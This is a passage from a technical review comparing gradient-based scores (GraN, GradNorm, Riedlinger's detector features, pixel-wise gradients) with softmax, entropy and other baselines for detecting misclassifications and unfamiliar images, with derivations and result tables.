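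| Score | Misclassified digits | Letters | Photographs | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 97.82 | 87.62 | 99.13 | 92.95 |
| Entropy | 97.74 | 88.44 | 99.42 | 93.52 |
| Gradient, L1 norm | 97.77 | 87.22 | 98.07 | 90.66 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 97.78 | 87.27 | 98.34 | 91.05 |

On misclassified digits, the L2 norm tied with the maximum softmax probability. It was 0.04 points lower, and the average for the maximum softmax probability has a standard error of 0.03. On letters, photographs and noise, both norms did slightly worse than both scores computed from the output alone.

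### Why the norm follows the softmax score

One would expect this tie from the last layer, where the gradient's L1 norm with the predicted label is 2(1 − p_max)‖h‖₁. Here p_max is the maximum softmax probability and h is the feature vector. The factor of 2 arises because the predicted class's probability is 1 − p_max below its target of 1, and the other classes' probabilities, whose targets are 0, add up to 1 − p_max. If all feature vectors had the same L1 norm, the gradient norm would rank inputs exactly as the softmax score does.

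Feature vectors vary in size, but this changes the ranking only when the variation outweighs the difference in confidence. Suppose the network classifies one digit with a probability of 0.999 and another with 0.90. The values of 1 − p_max are 0.001 and 0.1, so the first digit would need a feature vector more than 100 times as large to get the larger norm. If the probabilities were 0.90 and 0.88, a feature vector just over 1.2 times as large would be enough. Digits are easy to classify, so most predictions are probably close to certain, and differences in confidence decide most comparisons.

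The L2 norm behaves similarly. With ten classes, ‖p − t‖₂ is between 1.05 and 1.41 times (1 − p_max), depending on how the remaining probability is spread over the other nine classes.

Gradients at earlier layers are less closely tied to the softmax score, but backpropagation still starts from the same p − t. Suppose a network reads a handwritten 7 as a 1 with a probability of 0.999. The L2 norm of p − t is then at most 0.0014, whatever the true digit is. The other factors in the backward pass would have to be hundreds of times larger than usual for this error to produce a gradient as large as a doubtful prediction's. Confident errors therefore tend to have small gradients throughout the network.

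### What it means for errors to have larger gradients on average

Errors can still have larger gradients on average, and Riedlinger, Rottmann and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors*, derive the exact condition. Let g(x) be the gradient norm for input x, let ε(x) be the probability that the prediction for x is wrong, and let ε be the overall error rate. Then

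average norm of wrong predictions = E[g] + Cov(g, ε(x)) / ε

average norm of correct predictions = E[g] − Cov(g, ε(x)) / (1 − ε)

E[g] is the average gradient norm over all inputs, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the norm tends to be larger where errors are more likely. The average norm is higher for wrong predictions exactly when this covariance is positive.

Suppose half the inputs have a norm of 1 and an error rate of 2%, and the other half have a norm of 5 and an error rate of 10%. The average norm is 3, the overall error rate is 6% and the covariance is 0.08. Wrong predictions have an average norm of 4.33 and correct ones an average of 2.91. But a sixth of the errors have a norm of 1, so anyone who checked only the inputs with large norms would miss them.

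The derivation does not depend on g being a gradient. The same formulas hold for entropy or any other number computed from the input, so they give no reason to prefer gradients.

Riedlinger and colleagues also connect the condition to epistemic uncertainty. They argue that in an accurate model, the gradient with the predicted label is close to the gradient with the true label, and that a large gradient with the true label means the model still has something to learn from the input. The two gradients are identical when the prediction is correct but can differ greatly when it is wrong, and Riedlinger and colleagues note that the gradient with the predicted label is small whenever the output is sharply peaked. Aleatoric uncertainty can also produce a large norm. If an image deserves two labels equally and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, then ‖p − t‖₁ is 1, however well the model has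 learned.

### Training a second classifier on the gradients

A single norm discards most of the information in the gradient, so Oberdiek and colleagues also tried combining many features. They computed the gradient summaries separately for each layer, added the entropy of the output, and trained a second classifier, called a meta classifier, to separate correct predictions from wrong ones.

The best simple version was a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero. It scored 97.75 on misclassified digits, about the same as entropy alone, and 89.34 on letters, 0.9 points better than entropy. Without a penalty, the regression fell to 94.76 on misclassified digits and to 80.26 on photographs.

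A small neural network trained only on digits did much worse at first, scoring 80.55 on five collections of unfamiliar images taken together. Adding 200 images of uniform noise, labelled as wrong predictions, to its training data raised the score to 95.49. Adding 200 photographs and 200 characters from various alphabets as well raised it to 96.64, compared with 96.04 for entropy.

Almost all of this final advantage came from one collection, images of normally distributed noise, where the neural network reached 98.17 and entropy 94.36. The network did slightly worse than entropy on characters, printed letters and photographs. On misclassified digits it reached 96.68, a point below entropy. Oberdiek and colleagues did not train a meta classifier on output probabilities or activations with the same additional images, although they mention activations for future work. Some of the improvement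 may therefore come from the examples of noise and not from the gradients.

### GraN and the smoothed image

Lust and Condurache (2020), in *GraN*, changed the method so that it can detect some confident errors. Their detector works as follows:

1. Classify the image and keep the predicted class y.
2. Blur the image slightly and run the network again.
3. Compute the loss of the blurred image's output with y as the label, and backpropagate it.
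4. Take the L1 norm of the gradient separately for each layer's weights.
5. Use logistic regression to turn these norms into a probability that the original prediction was wrong.

With the blur, the label y comes from the original image and the output comes from the blurred one. At the last layer, the factor from the output therefore changes from 2(1 − p_max) to 2(1 − q), where q is the probability that the network gives to y on the blurred image. If the network assigns y a probability of 0.99 on the original image and 0.30 on the blurred one, the factor rises from 0.02 to 1.40, so the norm is large even though the original prediction was confident. This helps detect errors that depend on fine detail, including many adversarial alterations, but the norm stays small for a confident error if the network still gives y a high probability on the blurred image.

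Lust and Condurache tested GraN on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street), with classifiers that were 96.89%, 87.47% and 90.29% accurate, respectively. They compared it with LID, a method that measures how the network's activations lie relative to those of nearby training images. One test used ordinary errors, and another used images with enough random noise to make the network misclassify half of them. The AUROCs are again in percent.

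| Dataset | Ordinary errors, GraN | Ordinary errors, LID | Noisy images, GraN | Noisy images, LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.25 | 97.35 | 93.96 | 96.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.30 | 87.25 | 89.21 | 81.74 |
| SVHN | 91.86 | 83.49 | 87.75 | 80.81 |

Lust and Condurache also generated adversarial images with five attack methods. GraN's AUROC ranged from 84.70 to 99.98 across the attacks and datasets. On MNIST, it did worse than LID in every test. They suggest that an attack on a simple digit needs to change only a few details, which leaves little in the image that conflicts with the wrong prediction, so the gradient stays low.

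The researchers trained the logistic regression on the same kind of error they tested it on, so these figures do not show how GraN would perform on an unexpected attack. The attacks also targeted only the classifier, and an attacker who knew about GraN could try to keep the gradient norms low. The paper doesn't compare GraN with the maximum softmax probability, which gradient norms had failed to beat on EMNIST.

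GraN's main advantage over LID was its efficiency. On CIFAR-10, it needed 35 additional parameters, compared with LID's 307,266, and 0.5% of LID's computing time.

### Later tests of GraN

*Efficient detection of adversarial, out-of-distribution and other misclassified samples* (Lust and Condurache, 2021) repeated the tests with two larger networks, a DenseNet and a ResNet, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and added other detectors. The Mahalanobis method measures how far each layer's activations are from those typical of the nearest class. ODIN is an OOD detector that uses the input gradient to alter the image slightly before computing the softmax score. The table gives average AUROCs.

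| Task | GraN | Mahalanobis | Other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial images | 94.07 | 93.79 | 89.66 (LID) |
| Unfamiliar images | 98.67 | 98.42 | 92.41 (ODIN) |
| Ordinary errors and errors caused by noise | 89.20 | 73.44 | 76.14 (softmax with blur) |

GraN and the Mahalanobis method detect adversarial and unfamiliar images almost equally well. Both methods were trained on examples from the same attack or unfamiliar dataset they were tested on, and such examples would often be unavailable in practice.

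The tests on ordinary and noisy images are more informative about error detection. Lust and Condurache adjusted the noise until the network misclassified half of the images, and the detector had to separate the wrong predictions from the correct ones. Both groups were equally noisy, so recognising noise would not have helped. According to Lust and Condurache, the Mahalanobis method did badly because these images lie close to the boundary between classes, where right and wrong predictions have similar activations.

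The softmax method in the last row was a control for the blur. It showed a large gap on unaltered test images as well:

| Network and dataset, unaltered images | Softmax with blur | GraN |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 79.68 | 87.74 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 78.01 | 85.16 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 84.90 | 96.22 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 76.73 | 87.04 |

These are among the best results for gradients on ordinary errors, but the control may have been too weak. Lust and Condurache describe the control as based on the "difference of the softmax value of the predicted class", apparently between the original and the blurred image. This difference ignores how confident the original prediction was. It would be zero for a prediction with a probability of 0.50 on both images and also for one with 0.99 on both, whereas GraN's last-layer factor would be 1.00 for the first and 0.02 for the second. A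 fairer control would give the logistic regression both probabilities, which would show how much the gradients themselves contribute.

Lust and Condurache also tested which layers matter by dividing the layer norms into ten groups, from the first layers to the last, and training GraN on one group at a time. On some tasks almost any group did nearly as well as all the layers together, but on others every group did much worse. No part of the network was consistently best. Replacing the logistic regression with a neural network of two or three layers did not help.

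### The gradient of a single detected object

Classification is an unfavourable case for gradients, because one softmax output already summarises most of what the last layer's gradient contains. Object detection gives them more to work with. An object detector draws a box around each object in an image, and for each box it outputs a position and size, an objectness score (the probability that the box contains an object) and a probability for every class. Most detectors train with a loss that has a part for each of these:

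L = L_position + L_objectness + L_class

A detector can assign a high probability to "pedestrian" and still predict a box that covers only half of the person. The class probabilities would not reflect this error, but the position part of the loss might.

Applying the predicted-label method to a detector requires two changes. A detector predicts a list of boxes, and using the whole list as the label would give one gradient for the entire image and no information about any particular box. Riedlinger and colleagues therefore use a single predicted box as the label. A second change is needed because the loss then treats every other object the detector found as a mistake, so the gradient mostly describes how to make the network stop detecting those objects.

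To avoid this, they compute the loss only over candidate boxes for the same object. A detector typically predicts several overlapping boxes for each object and keeps the one with the highest score. The candidates are the boxes that share the kept box's class, have at least a minimum score, and have an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5 with the kept box. IoU is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

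The position loss must include the other candidates, because the chosen box matches itself exactly and its own loss is often zero. The position gradient therefore measures how much the other candidates disagree with the chosen box. Suppose a detector has three candidates for one pedestrian, with widths of 40, 42 and 55 pixels, and chooses the first. With a squared-error loss, their contributions to the gradient at the output are proportional to 0, 2 and 15. If the widths were 40, 41 and 40, the contributions would be proportional to 0, 1 and 0.

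Riedlinger and colleagues compute these gradients for the last two layers and for each part of the loss separately. They summarise each gradient by its minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, L1 norm and L2 norm. The detector YOLOv3 has six such gradients per box, which gives 36 features. They train a set of small decision trees on these features either to predict whether the box is a false detection or to estimate its overlap with the true box.

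### Comparison with dropout and ensembles

The main alternatives run the detector several times and measure how much the outputs vary. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units in each of 30 runs. A deep ensemble uses five separately trained networks. MetaDetect runs the detector only once and uses the box's outputs and statistics about the other candidate boxes. Riedlinger and colleagues trained decision trees on each set of features, using YOLOv3 as the detector. They used three datasets: Pascal VOC and COCO, which contain everyday photographs, and KITTI, which contains street scenes. The table gives AUROCs in percent for detecting false boxes.

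| Features | Pascal VOC | COCO | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectness score, no decision trees | 90.68 | 82.97 | 96.53 |
| All class probabilities | 93.81 | 82.91 | 97.07 |
| Gradients, L2 norms only | 94.76 | 86.05 | 97.31 |
| Gradients, all features | 95.80 | 88.07 | 98.04 |
| MetaDetect | 95.78 | 87.16 | 98.23 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96.72 | 89.04 | 97.60 |
| Deep ensemble | 96.87 | 88.97 | 97.98 |
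| Dropout, ensemble and MetaDetect | 97.66 | 91.14 | 98.56 |
| The same three with gradients | 97.95 | 91.65 | 98.74 |

Unlike on EMNIST, gradients did clearly better than the class probabilities. They did about as well as MetaDetect, but dropout and ensembles did better on the everyday photographs. Adding gradients to all the other features improved the AUROC by 0.2 to 0.5 points. It helped more in estimating the overlap with the true box, where the share of variance the trees explained (R²) rose from 69.4% to 72.3% on Pascal VOC and from 54.1% to 56.1% on COCO.

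The comparison with dropout and ensembles depends on which of their features are included. The table uses only the standard deviations across runs, because Riedlinger and colleagues wanted to isolate the uncertainty. The *Supplementary Material to Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* also includes the average outputs, and dropout then reaches 97.42 on Pascal VOC and 98.43 on KITTI, ahead of the gradient features on both.

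Results also varied between detectors. For Faster R-CNN on Pascal VOC, gradients reached 95.88 and MetaDetect 94.43. Gradients explained 59.4% of the variance in overlap, and MetaDetect explained 47.9%. For Cascade R-CNN, the most accurate of the four detectors, the plain score reached 94.11 on COCO, slightly above the gradient features at 93.97. Combining gradients with MetaDetect gave 94.78.

### What the gradients add to a detector's outputs

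The supplementary material includes the most direct forward-only baseline, which uses the same decision trees trained on the box's raw outputs (position, size, objectness score and class probabilities).

| Features, YOLOv3 | VOC, AUROC | VOC, R² | COCO, AUROC | COCO, R² | KITTI, AUROC | KITTI, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw outputs | 95.84 | 60.67 | 86.31 | 44.32 | 98.35 | 86.34 |
| Gradients | 95.80 | 62.50 | 86.94 | 44.90 | 98.04 | 85.28 |
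| Both | 96.51 | 65.24 | 87.54 | 47.67 | 98.57 | 87.83 |

(The COCO figure for gradients is lower here than the 88.07 in the main paper.) Raw outputs and gradients perform about equally well, so much of the gradients' advantage over class probabilities disappears once the baseline includes the position, size and objectness of the box. But combining them improved on the better of the two on every measure, by 0.2 to 0.7 points of AUROC and 1.5 to 2.8 points of R², so the gradient features contain useful information that the outputs for a single box do not.

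This additional information could come from the forward pass alone. On KITTI, the AUROC was 98.04 with gradients from the last layer alone and 98.19 with gradients from the last five layers. As in a classifier, the last layer's gradient depends only on results of the forward pass, which here are the outputs for the candidate boxes and the activations that enter the layer. Since the raw outputs describe only the chosen box, the gain may come from the other candidates or from the activations. Training the trees directly on activations would help distinguish these explanations, but Riedlinger and colleagues do not report such a test. Earlier layers helped more with estimating overlap, where R² rose from 84.4% with one layer to 86.2% with five.

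### Calibration, missed pedestrians and cost

A score is calibrated if its values match the observed frequencies, so that about 30 of every 100 boxes with a confidence of 0.3 are correct. On Pascal VOC, YOLOv3's objectness score had an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and frequency) of 0.040. Decision trees using gradient features had an error of 0.005, but they did just as well with other features, and their error was 0.002 with the entropy of the class probabilities alone. The improvement comes from fitting the trees to labelled detections, not from the gradients.

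Riedlinger and colleagues also examined pedestrian detection in KITTI, where a missed detection could be dangerous. The test images contained 1,152 pedestrians. If a user accepted about 100 misses, filtering boxes with gradient features instead of the objectness score reduced false detections by almost 100. MetaDetect did about as well. Combining dropout, ensembles, MetaDetect and gradients reduced false detections by about 250. The benefit shrank when the user accepted more than 200 misses.

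Better error detection did not always make the detector more accurate. The researchers used the trees' confidence instead of the objectness score to decide which boxes to keep. MetaDetect then improved the best mean average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, by about two points, while gradient features alone matched the objectness score's best result.

The gradients take fairly little time to compute. On KITTI, YOLOv3 processed 43.5 images per second without any uncertainty estimate, 34.8 with last-layer gradients, 31.5 with 30 dropout runs and 9.2 with an ensemble of five networks run one after another. The speed with gradients depends on using explicit formulas for them, because ordinary automatic differentiation, one box at a time, is much slower. It also depends on first discarding boxes with very low scores, which leaves about 150 per image.

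### One gradient per pixel

In semantic segmentation, a network assigns each pixel a class, such as road, car or vegetation. A separate backward pass for each of about a million pixels would be too slow. *Pixel-Wise Gradient Uncertainty for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Maag and Riedlinger, 2024) computes the last-layer gradient norm at each pixel without backpropagation, directly from the output probabilities and the activations entering the layer. Computing the norms added about 1% to the running time, while 25 dropout runs more than doubled it.

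Maag and Riedlinger tested these scores on Cityscapes, a dataset of German street scenes, using two versions of a segmentation network. They removed pixels in order of uncertainty and measured the gap between the remaining error and that of a perfect ordering, so lower values are better. The gradient norm computed with the predicted label scored 0.0268 on one network and 0.0365 on the other, compared with 0.0277 and 0.0327 for the maximum softmax probability. As on EMNIST, neither score was consistently better.

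Gradients were more useful for whole segments, the connected areas that the network assigns to one class. Maag and Riedlinger computed the mean and variance of several gradient norms over each segment, its interior and its boundary, and trained a linear model to recognise segments that do not overlap any true object of their class. The gradient features did better than MetaSeg, an existing set of features based on the softmax output and the segment's shape, for one network, but were 0.41 AUROC points behind it for the other. Adding gradient features to MetaSeg improved the AUROC by up to 1.02 points and the R² for estimating overlap by up to 3.98 points. These gains resemble those in object detection, although the two studies share an author and so are not independent.

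Maag and Riedlinger also used the scores to find objects absent from the network's training data, such as obstacles on a road. For this task, they computed the scores with a uniform label instead of the predicted one. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a method finds most of the pixels belonging to such objects with few false alarms.

| Dataset | Gradient norm, uniform label | Entropy | Maximum softmax probability |
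|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound | 69.3 | 52.0 | 30.1 |
| Fishyscapes LostAndFound | 26.9 | 14.0 | 5.6 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 42.8 | 31.6 | 28.0 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 16.5 | 20.6 | 15.7 |

The gradient norm was better than entropy on three of the four datasets. A method that retrains the network to be uncertain about examples of unfamiliar objects did better on all four, with results between 44.3 and 85.5.

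The score in these tests may not be a gradient norm. Maag and Riedlinger's formula gives each class an entry proportional to pₖ(1 − tₖ), while the exact gradient of the cross-entropy loss has pₖ − tₖ. With the predicted label, this difference only halves the L1 norm and leaves the ranking unchanged. With a uniform label, their score rises as the output becomes less confident, while the exact norm falls. They use a norm with an exponent of 0.5, which gives small entries more weight than the L1 norm does. Between the output (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) and the less confident output (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), the factor from the probabilities rises from 1.28 to 1.98 by their formula but falls from 3.30 to 0.46 by the exact one. Maag and Riedlinger treat a high score as a sign of an unfamiliar object, which makes sense only if the score rises as confidence falls. If their experiments used the formula as printed,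 the results support a score that behaves like entropy multiplied by the size of the activations, and provide little evidence about the true gradient with a uniform label.

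## GradNorm and the detection of unfamiliar images

Researchers who use gradients to detect unfamiliar images have made two opposite predictions. Lee and AlRegib (2020), in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, expected unfamiliar images to have larger gradients, because a network would have to change more to represent them. A year later, Huang and colleagues built GradNorm expecting familiar images to have larger gradients. Both methods did well in their first tests. They use different losses and substitute labels, so each prediction can be correct for its own score.

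### Confounding labels

A training step changes the weights by an amount proportional to the gradient. Lee and AlRegib therefore treat the length of the gradient as a distance between the current network and one that would fit the input better. They compute it without the true label by using a "confounding label", which differs from every label in the training data. Each training label marks exactly one class, so a confounding label marks several or none.

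Suppose a network has learned to tell dogs from horses, and it receives a photograph labeled "car". If the photograph shows a dog, the network already has features for it and only has to connect them to the new label. If the photograph shows something unfamiliar, the network also has to learn new features, so the gradient should be larger.

In their experiments, Lee and AlRegib mark every class as present and use binary cross-entropy, a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. They compute the squared L2 norm of the gradient for each set of weights and biases in the network, then train a small second network to recognise unfamiliar images from these norms. The table gives AUROCs in percent. The Mahalanobis results use the method's optional input processing and combine several layers.

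| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 88.30 | 97.10 | 99.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 90.06 | 99.68 | 93.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 92.79 | 99.86 | 99.86 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 81.50 | 95.05 | 99.79 |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 83.69 | 99.23 | 99.77 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 82.85 | 99.54 | 99.93 |

As with GraN, these figures are hard to generalise from, because the second network was trained on gradients from the same unfamiliar dataset that it was tested on. Huang and colleagues tried the method on ImageNet, training with random noise instead of unfamiliar images, and its average AUROC was 78.27, compared with 86.31 for GradNorm. The method did better than GradNorm on one of the four test sets, a collection of textures.

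Lee and AlRegib also trained detectors for corrupted images. On CIFAR-10, they separated clean from corrupted images almost perfectly, even when the corruption was mild. On traffic signs, the AUROC was 50.20 for the mildest noise, which is about chance, but rose to 94.81 for the strongest.

*Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (Lee, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) develops the theory further. It defines a network's "purview" as the additional capacity the network would need to represent an input. In the paper's example, one network has learned the digits 0 and 6, and another has learned 0, 6 and 7. Both receive a 1. The first network has features only for curves and crossings. The second also has a feature for straight lines, which it can use to represent the 1, so under the theory its gradient should be smaller. But neither network has a class for 1, so both predictions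 are wrong. Even if the theory is right, the gradient measures missing features rather than error.

### GradNorm's opposite prediction

GradNorm measures how far the softmax output is from a uniform distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence equals the cross-entropy loss with a uniform label minus a constant, so the two have the same gradient. A network usually concentrates its probability on one class when an image is familiar, so the gradient should be large. GradNorm uses the L1 norm of the last layer's gradient as its score and flags images with low scores as unfamiliar.

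The two methods start the backward pass from different quantities. For the uniform label, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit zₖ is

pₖ − 1/C

For a label that marks every class as present, binary cross-entropy normally turns each logit into its own probability with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Averaged over the classes, its derivative is

(σ(zₖ) − 1)/C

The first derivative is zero for every class when the probabilities are equal. The second approaches zero for every class only when all the logits are very high.

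Suppose a three-class network outputs the logits (4, 0, 0) for one image and (0, −4, −4) for another. The softmax probabilities are the same for both, about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, so the derivatives for the uniform label are also the same. With the all-positive label, the absolute derivatives sum to 0.34 for the first image and 0.82 for the second. Lee and AlRegib's gradient can therefore respond when all the logits are lower by the same amount, which doesn't change the softmax probabilities. Igoe and colleagues describe both methods as using a uniform target, which makes the disagreement look greater than it is.

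### Results on ImageNet

Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm on a ResNetv2-101 trained on ImageNet. The unfamiliar images came from iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (both scenes) and Textures, and belonged to classes that do not appear in ImageNet. They compared GradNorm mainly with the energy score, a baseline that needs only a forward pass. The version used here equals log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is high when the logits are high. The table gives averages over the four sets.

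| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.96 | 79.29 |
| ODIN | 72.99 | 82.56 |
| Energy | 71.03 | 82.74 |
| Mahalanobis | 81.69 | 62.02 |
| GradNorm | 54.70 | 86.31 |

GradNorm wrongly accepted a smaller share of unfamiliar images (FPR95) than the energy score, by 16 percentage points. On a second network, a DenseNet-121, its FPR95 was 10 points lower, but its AUROC was less than one point higher (88.07 versus 87.30).

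These results depend on several choices, including the layer and the label. AUROC was 86.31 using the last layer alone, 85.11 using the last of the network's four blocks, 76.41 using the first block, and 81.14 using all the weights. Using the predicted label reverses the direction of the score, and FPR95 on SUN was 48 points worse even after Huang and colleagues flipped the sign.

The choice of norm mattered just as much. With the L2 norm instead of the L1 norm, GradNorm's average FPR95 rose to 76.83 and its AUROC fell to 79.00, both worse than the energy score's. No norm was best on every dataset. Lowering the exponent from 1 to 0.8 cut the FPR95 on Textures from 61.42 to 33.40 but raised it on iNaturalist from 50.03 to 66.25. Huang and colleagues describe GradNorm as free of hyperparameters, and a user does not need to tune anything. But they compared the layers and norms on the same images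 they used for the main results, so GradNorm's reported margin over the energy score may be somewhat too large.

GradNorm also became less accurate on larger networks. In a family of five networks, its AUROC fell from 84.63 on one with 101 layers to 78.89 on one with the same depth and three times the width.

### Computing the score without a backward pass

By the last-layer formula, GradNorm's score is a product of two numbers:

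score = ‖h‖₁ · Σₖ |pₖ − 1/C|

The GradNorm score is the product of two numbers, the size of the feature vector and the distance of the output from a uniform distribution. Both are available after the forward pass. Huang and colleagues derived this product themselves and presented it as an advantage of gradients, which combine information from the features and the output. Igoe and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion, that the gradient is unnecessary because anyone can multiply the two numbers directly.

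Multiplying feature size by distance from uniform does help on ImageNet. Huang and colleagues found an AUROC of 74.65 for feature size alone, 81.66 for distance from uniform alone, and 86.31 for the product. In another experiment, they divided the logits by a temperature of 0.0625, which multiplies them by 16, and the softmax became almost one-hot for nearly every image. The distance from uniform was then about the same for all of them, so GradNorm's AUROC fell to 74.74, almost the same as for feature size alone.

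Igoe and colleagues tested whether feature size helps on other data and whether other products do as well as GradNorm. The table gives AUROCs. GradNorm multiplies the distance from uniform by the feature size, ‖h‖₁, so the difference between the first two scores is the effect of including feature size.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Distance from uniform | GradNorm | ‖h‖₁ × energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
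| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 0.974 | 0.896 | 0.928 |
| MNIST | SVHN | 0.990 | 0.971 | 0.980 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 0.928 | 0.913 | 0.860 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.948 | 0.995 | 0.957 |
| SVHN | MNIST | 0.811 | 0.735 | 0.740 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.955 | 0.926 | 0.914 |
| Average of the six | | 0.935 | 0.906 | 0.896 |
| ImageNet | Average of four sets | 0.816 | 0.864 | 0.879 |

Feature size lowered the AUROC in five of the six small tests and raised it on ImageNet. The product of feature size and energy, which doesn't correspond to any gradient that either group proposed, beat GradNorm on all four ImageNet sets. Igoe and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.917 by measuring h with an exponent of 0.3 instead of the L1 norm, but they acknowledge that they chose the exponent using the test data.

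They also introduced a gradient score of their own, ExGrad, which averages the norms for all possible labels, weighted by the model's own probabilities. At the last layer this comes to

2‖h‖₁ · Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ)

High ExGrad values indicate unfamiliar images. Its average AUROC was 0.925 on the small datasets but only 0.694 on ImageNet. Much of this failure comes from multiplying two factors that work against each other on ImageNet, where familiar images tend to have larger feature vectors, which raise the score, and more confident outputs, which lower it. The output factor alone reached 0.799. However, Igoe and colleagues found that the product still reached only 0.748 when they inverted the output factor so that both factors moved the score in the same direction. They could not explain this result and suspect it is related to the number of classes.

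### Ambiguous images and the number of classes

When a classifier has many classes, its output's distance from the uniform distribution is a poor indicator of whether it has settled on one answer. For example, an ImageNet classifier's output is far from uniform over its 1,000 classes whether it is certain of one class or splits its probability evenly between two.

| Output over 1,000 classes | Distance from uniform | Maximum softmax probability |
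|---|---|---|
| All on one class | 1.998 | 1.0 |
| Half on each of two classes | 1.996 | 0.5 |
| Even over all classes | 0 | 0.001 |

GradNorm treats the first two outputs as almost equally familiar if their feature vectors are the same size. This helps it detect unfamiliar images, because many ImageNet photographs show several objects and lead the model to split its probability among a few labels. It is a drawback for detecting errors, because a model that splits its probability between two classes is more likely to be wrong. The same property may explain why GradNorm beat the maximum softmax probability in Zhu and colleagues' comparison only when misclassified ImageNet images also counted as familiar.

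### Whether the gradient measures missing features

Lee and AlRegib reason that an unfamiliar image needs a large update because most of a deep network extracts features, and the existing features do not fit the image. Igoe and colleagues call this the feature-extraction hypothesis. They object that a gradient computed from a single image shows only how to change the output for that image. The network could produce any desired output for that image without learning anything about how images relate to classes, because the loss does not constrain its outputs for other images.

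To test the hypothesis, they designed a score called BatchGrad. It adds one correctly labelled training image from each class to the loss, so that lowering the loss requires fitting the new image while still classifying the familiar ones. If large gradients came from missing features, gradients from all layers should detect unfamiliar images better than gradients from the last layer alone, which extracts no features. Instead, the last layer did better, with an average AUROC of 0.925 over the six small tests, compared with 0.787 for all layers.

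This is evidence that the hypothesis does not explain whole-network gradient norms, but the result for all layers varied greatly between tests, with a standard deviation of 0.224. A single norm also adds up entries from every layer, so noise in some layers could hide a useful signal in others. Lee and AlRegib's detector avoids this problem by keeping a separate norm for each set of weights.

The exact factorisation holds only for gradients at the last layer. For an earlier fully connected layer, the gradient is δaᵀ, where a is the layer's input and δ is the error signal backpropagated through all the later layers. The forward pass computes a but not δ. Igoe and colleagues' proof that GradNorm needs no backward pass therefore doesn't extend to gradients at earlier layers, where they have only experimental evidence that the backward pass adds nothing.

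### Conflicting results on CIFAR-10

Huang and colleagues also tested GradNorm on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-20 and four unfamiliar datasets. Its average AUROC was 93.12, compared with 92.59 for the energy score and 89.59 for the maximum softmax probability. *GradOrth* (Behpour, Doan and colleagues, 2023) reports almost the same AUROC for GradNorm, 93.04, with a DenseNet and six datasets.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports a very different figure. It compares about 40 detection methods under the same conditions and divides the unfamiliar images into near and far sets. For CIFAR-10, the near sets are photographs of other kinds of objects, and the far sets are digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, the benchmark divides the sets by how hard they are for existing detectors. The table gives AUROCs. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

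| Familiar data | GradNorm, near | Softmax, near | GradNorm, far | Softmax, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 54.90 | 88.03 | 57.55 | 90.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.13 | 80.27 | 69.14 | 77.76 |
| ImageNet-200 | 72.75 | 83.34 | 84.26 | 90.13 |
| ImageNet | 72.96 | 76.02 | 90.25 | 85.23 |

GradNorm was only slightly better than chance on CIFAR-10, and it beat the maximum softmax probability in one of the eight comparisons, on the far sets for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figures are averages over three training runs that gave similar results, so a single unlucky run can't explain the weak result there.

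The choice of test images explains only part of the gap. Three of the four far sets (SVHN, Textures and Places365) also appear in Huang and colleagues' test, where GradNorm averaged 90.9 on them. The fourth is MNIST. An overall average of 57.55 means that GradNorm averaged at most 76.7 on the other three, even if it scored 0 on MNIST by ranking every image the wrong way round. The networks or the implementations must account for the rest of the gap.

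### Why the size of the features can mislead

Zhang and colleagues found no method that was best on every dataset, and they attribute this partly to inconsistent evaluation in earlier work. A more specific cause may be GradNorm's formula, in which the distance from uniform hardly changes once a model is fairly confident. With ten classes, the distance is about 1.80 when the top probability is 0.999 and 1.60 when it is 0.90. A feature vector h that is 13% larger is enough to cancel this difference. If the gradient were computed with the predicted label instead of a uniform target, h would have to be about 100 times as large to cancel the difference between the same two predictions. On a dataset like CIFAR-10, where the benchmark's ResNet-18 classifies 95% of the test images correctly and is probably confident about most of them, GradNorm mostly ranks images by the size of h.

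Training does not ensure that familiar images have larger feature vectors than unfamiliar ones. The cross-entropy loss depends on h only through the logits, and a network with ten classes usually has many more than ten features. Any part of h that leaves the logits unchanged, or shifts them all by the same amount, does not change the loss but still contributes to the GradNorm score.

Suppose a network with two classes has three features. The first feature is the logit for one class, the second is the logit for the other, and the third has no effect.

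| Image | Features h | Top probability | Distance from uniform | ‖h‖₁ | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | (6, 0, 1) | 0.998 | 0.995 | 7 | 6.97 |
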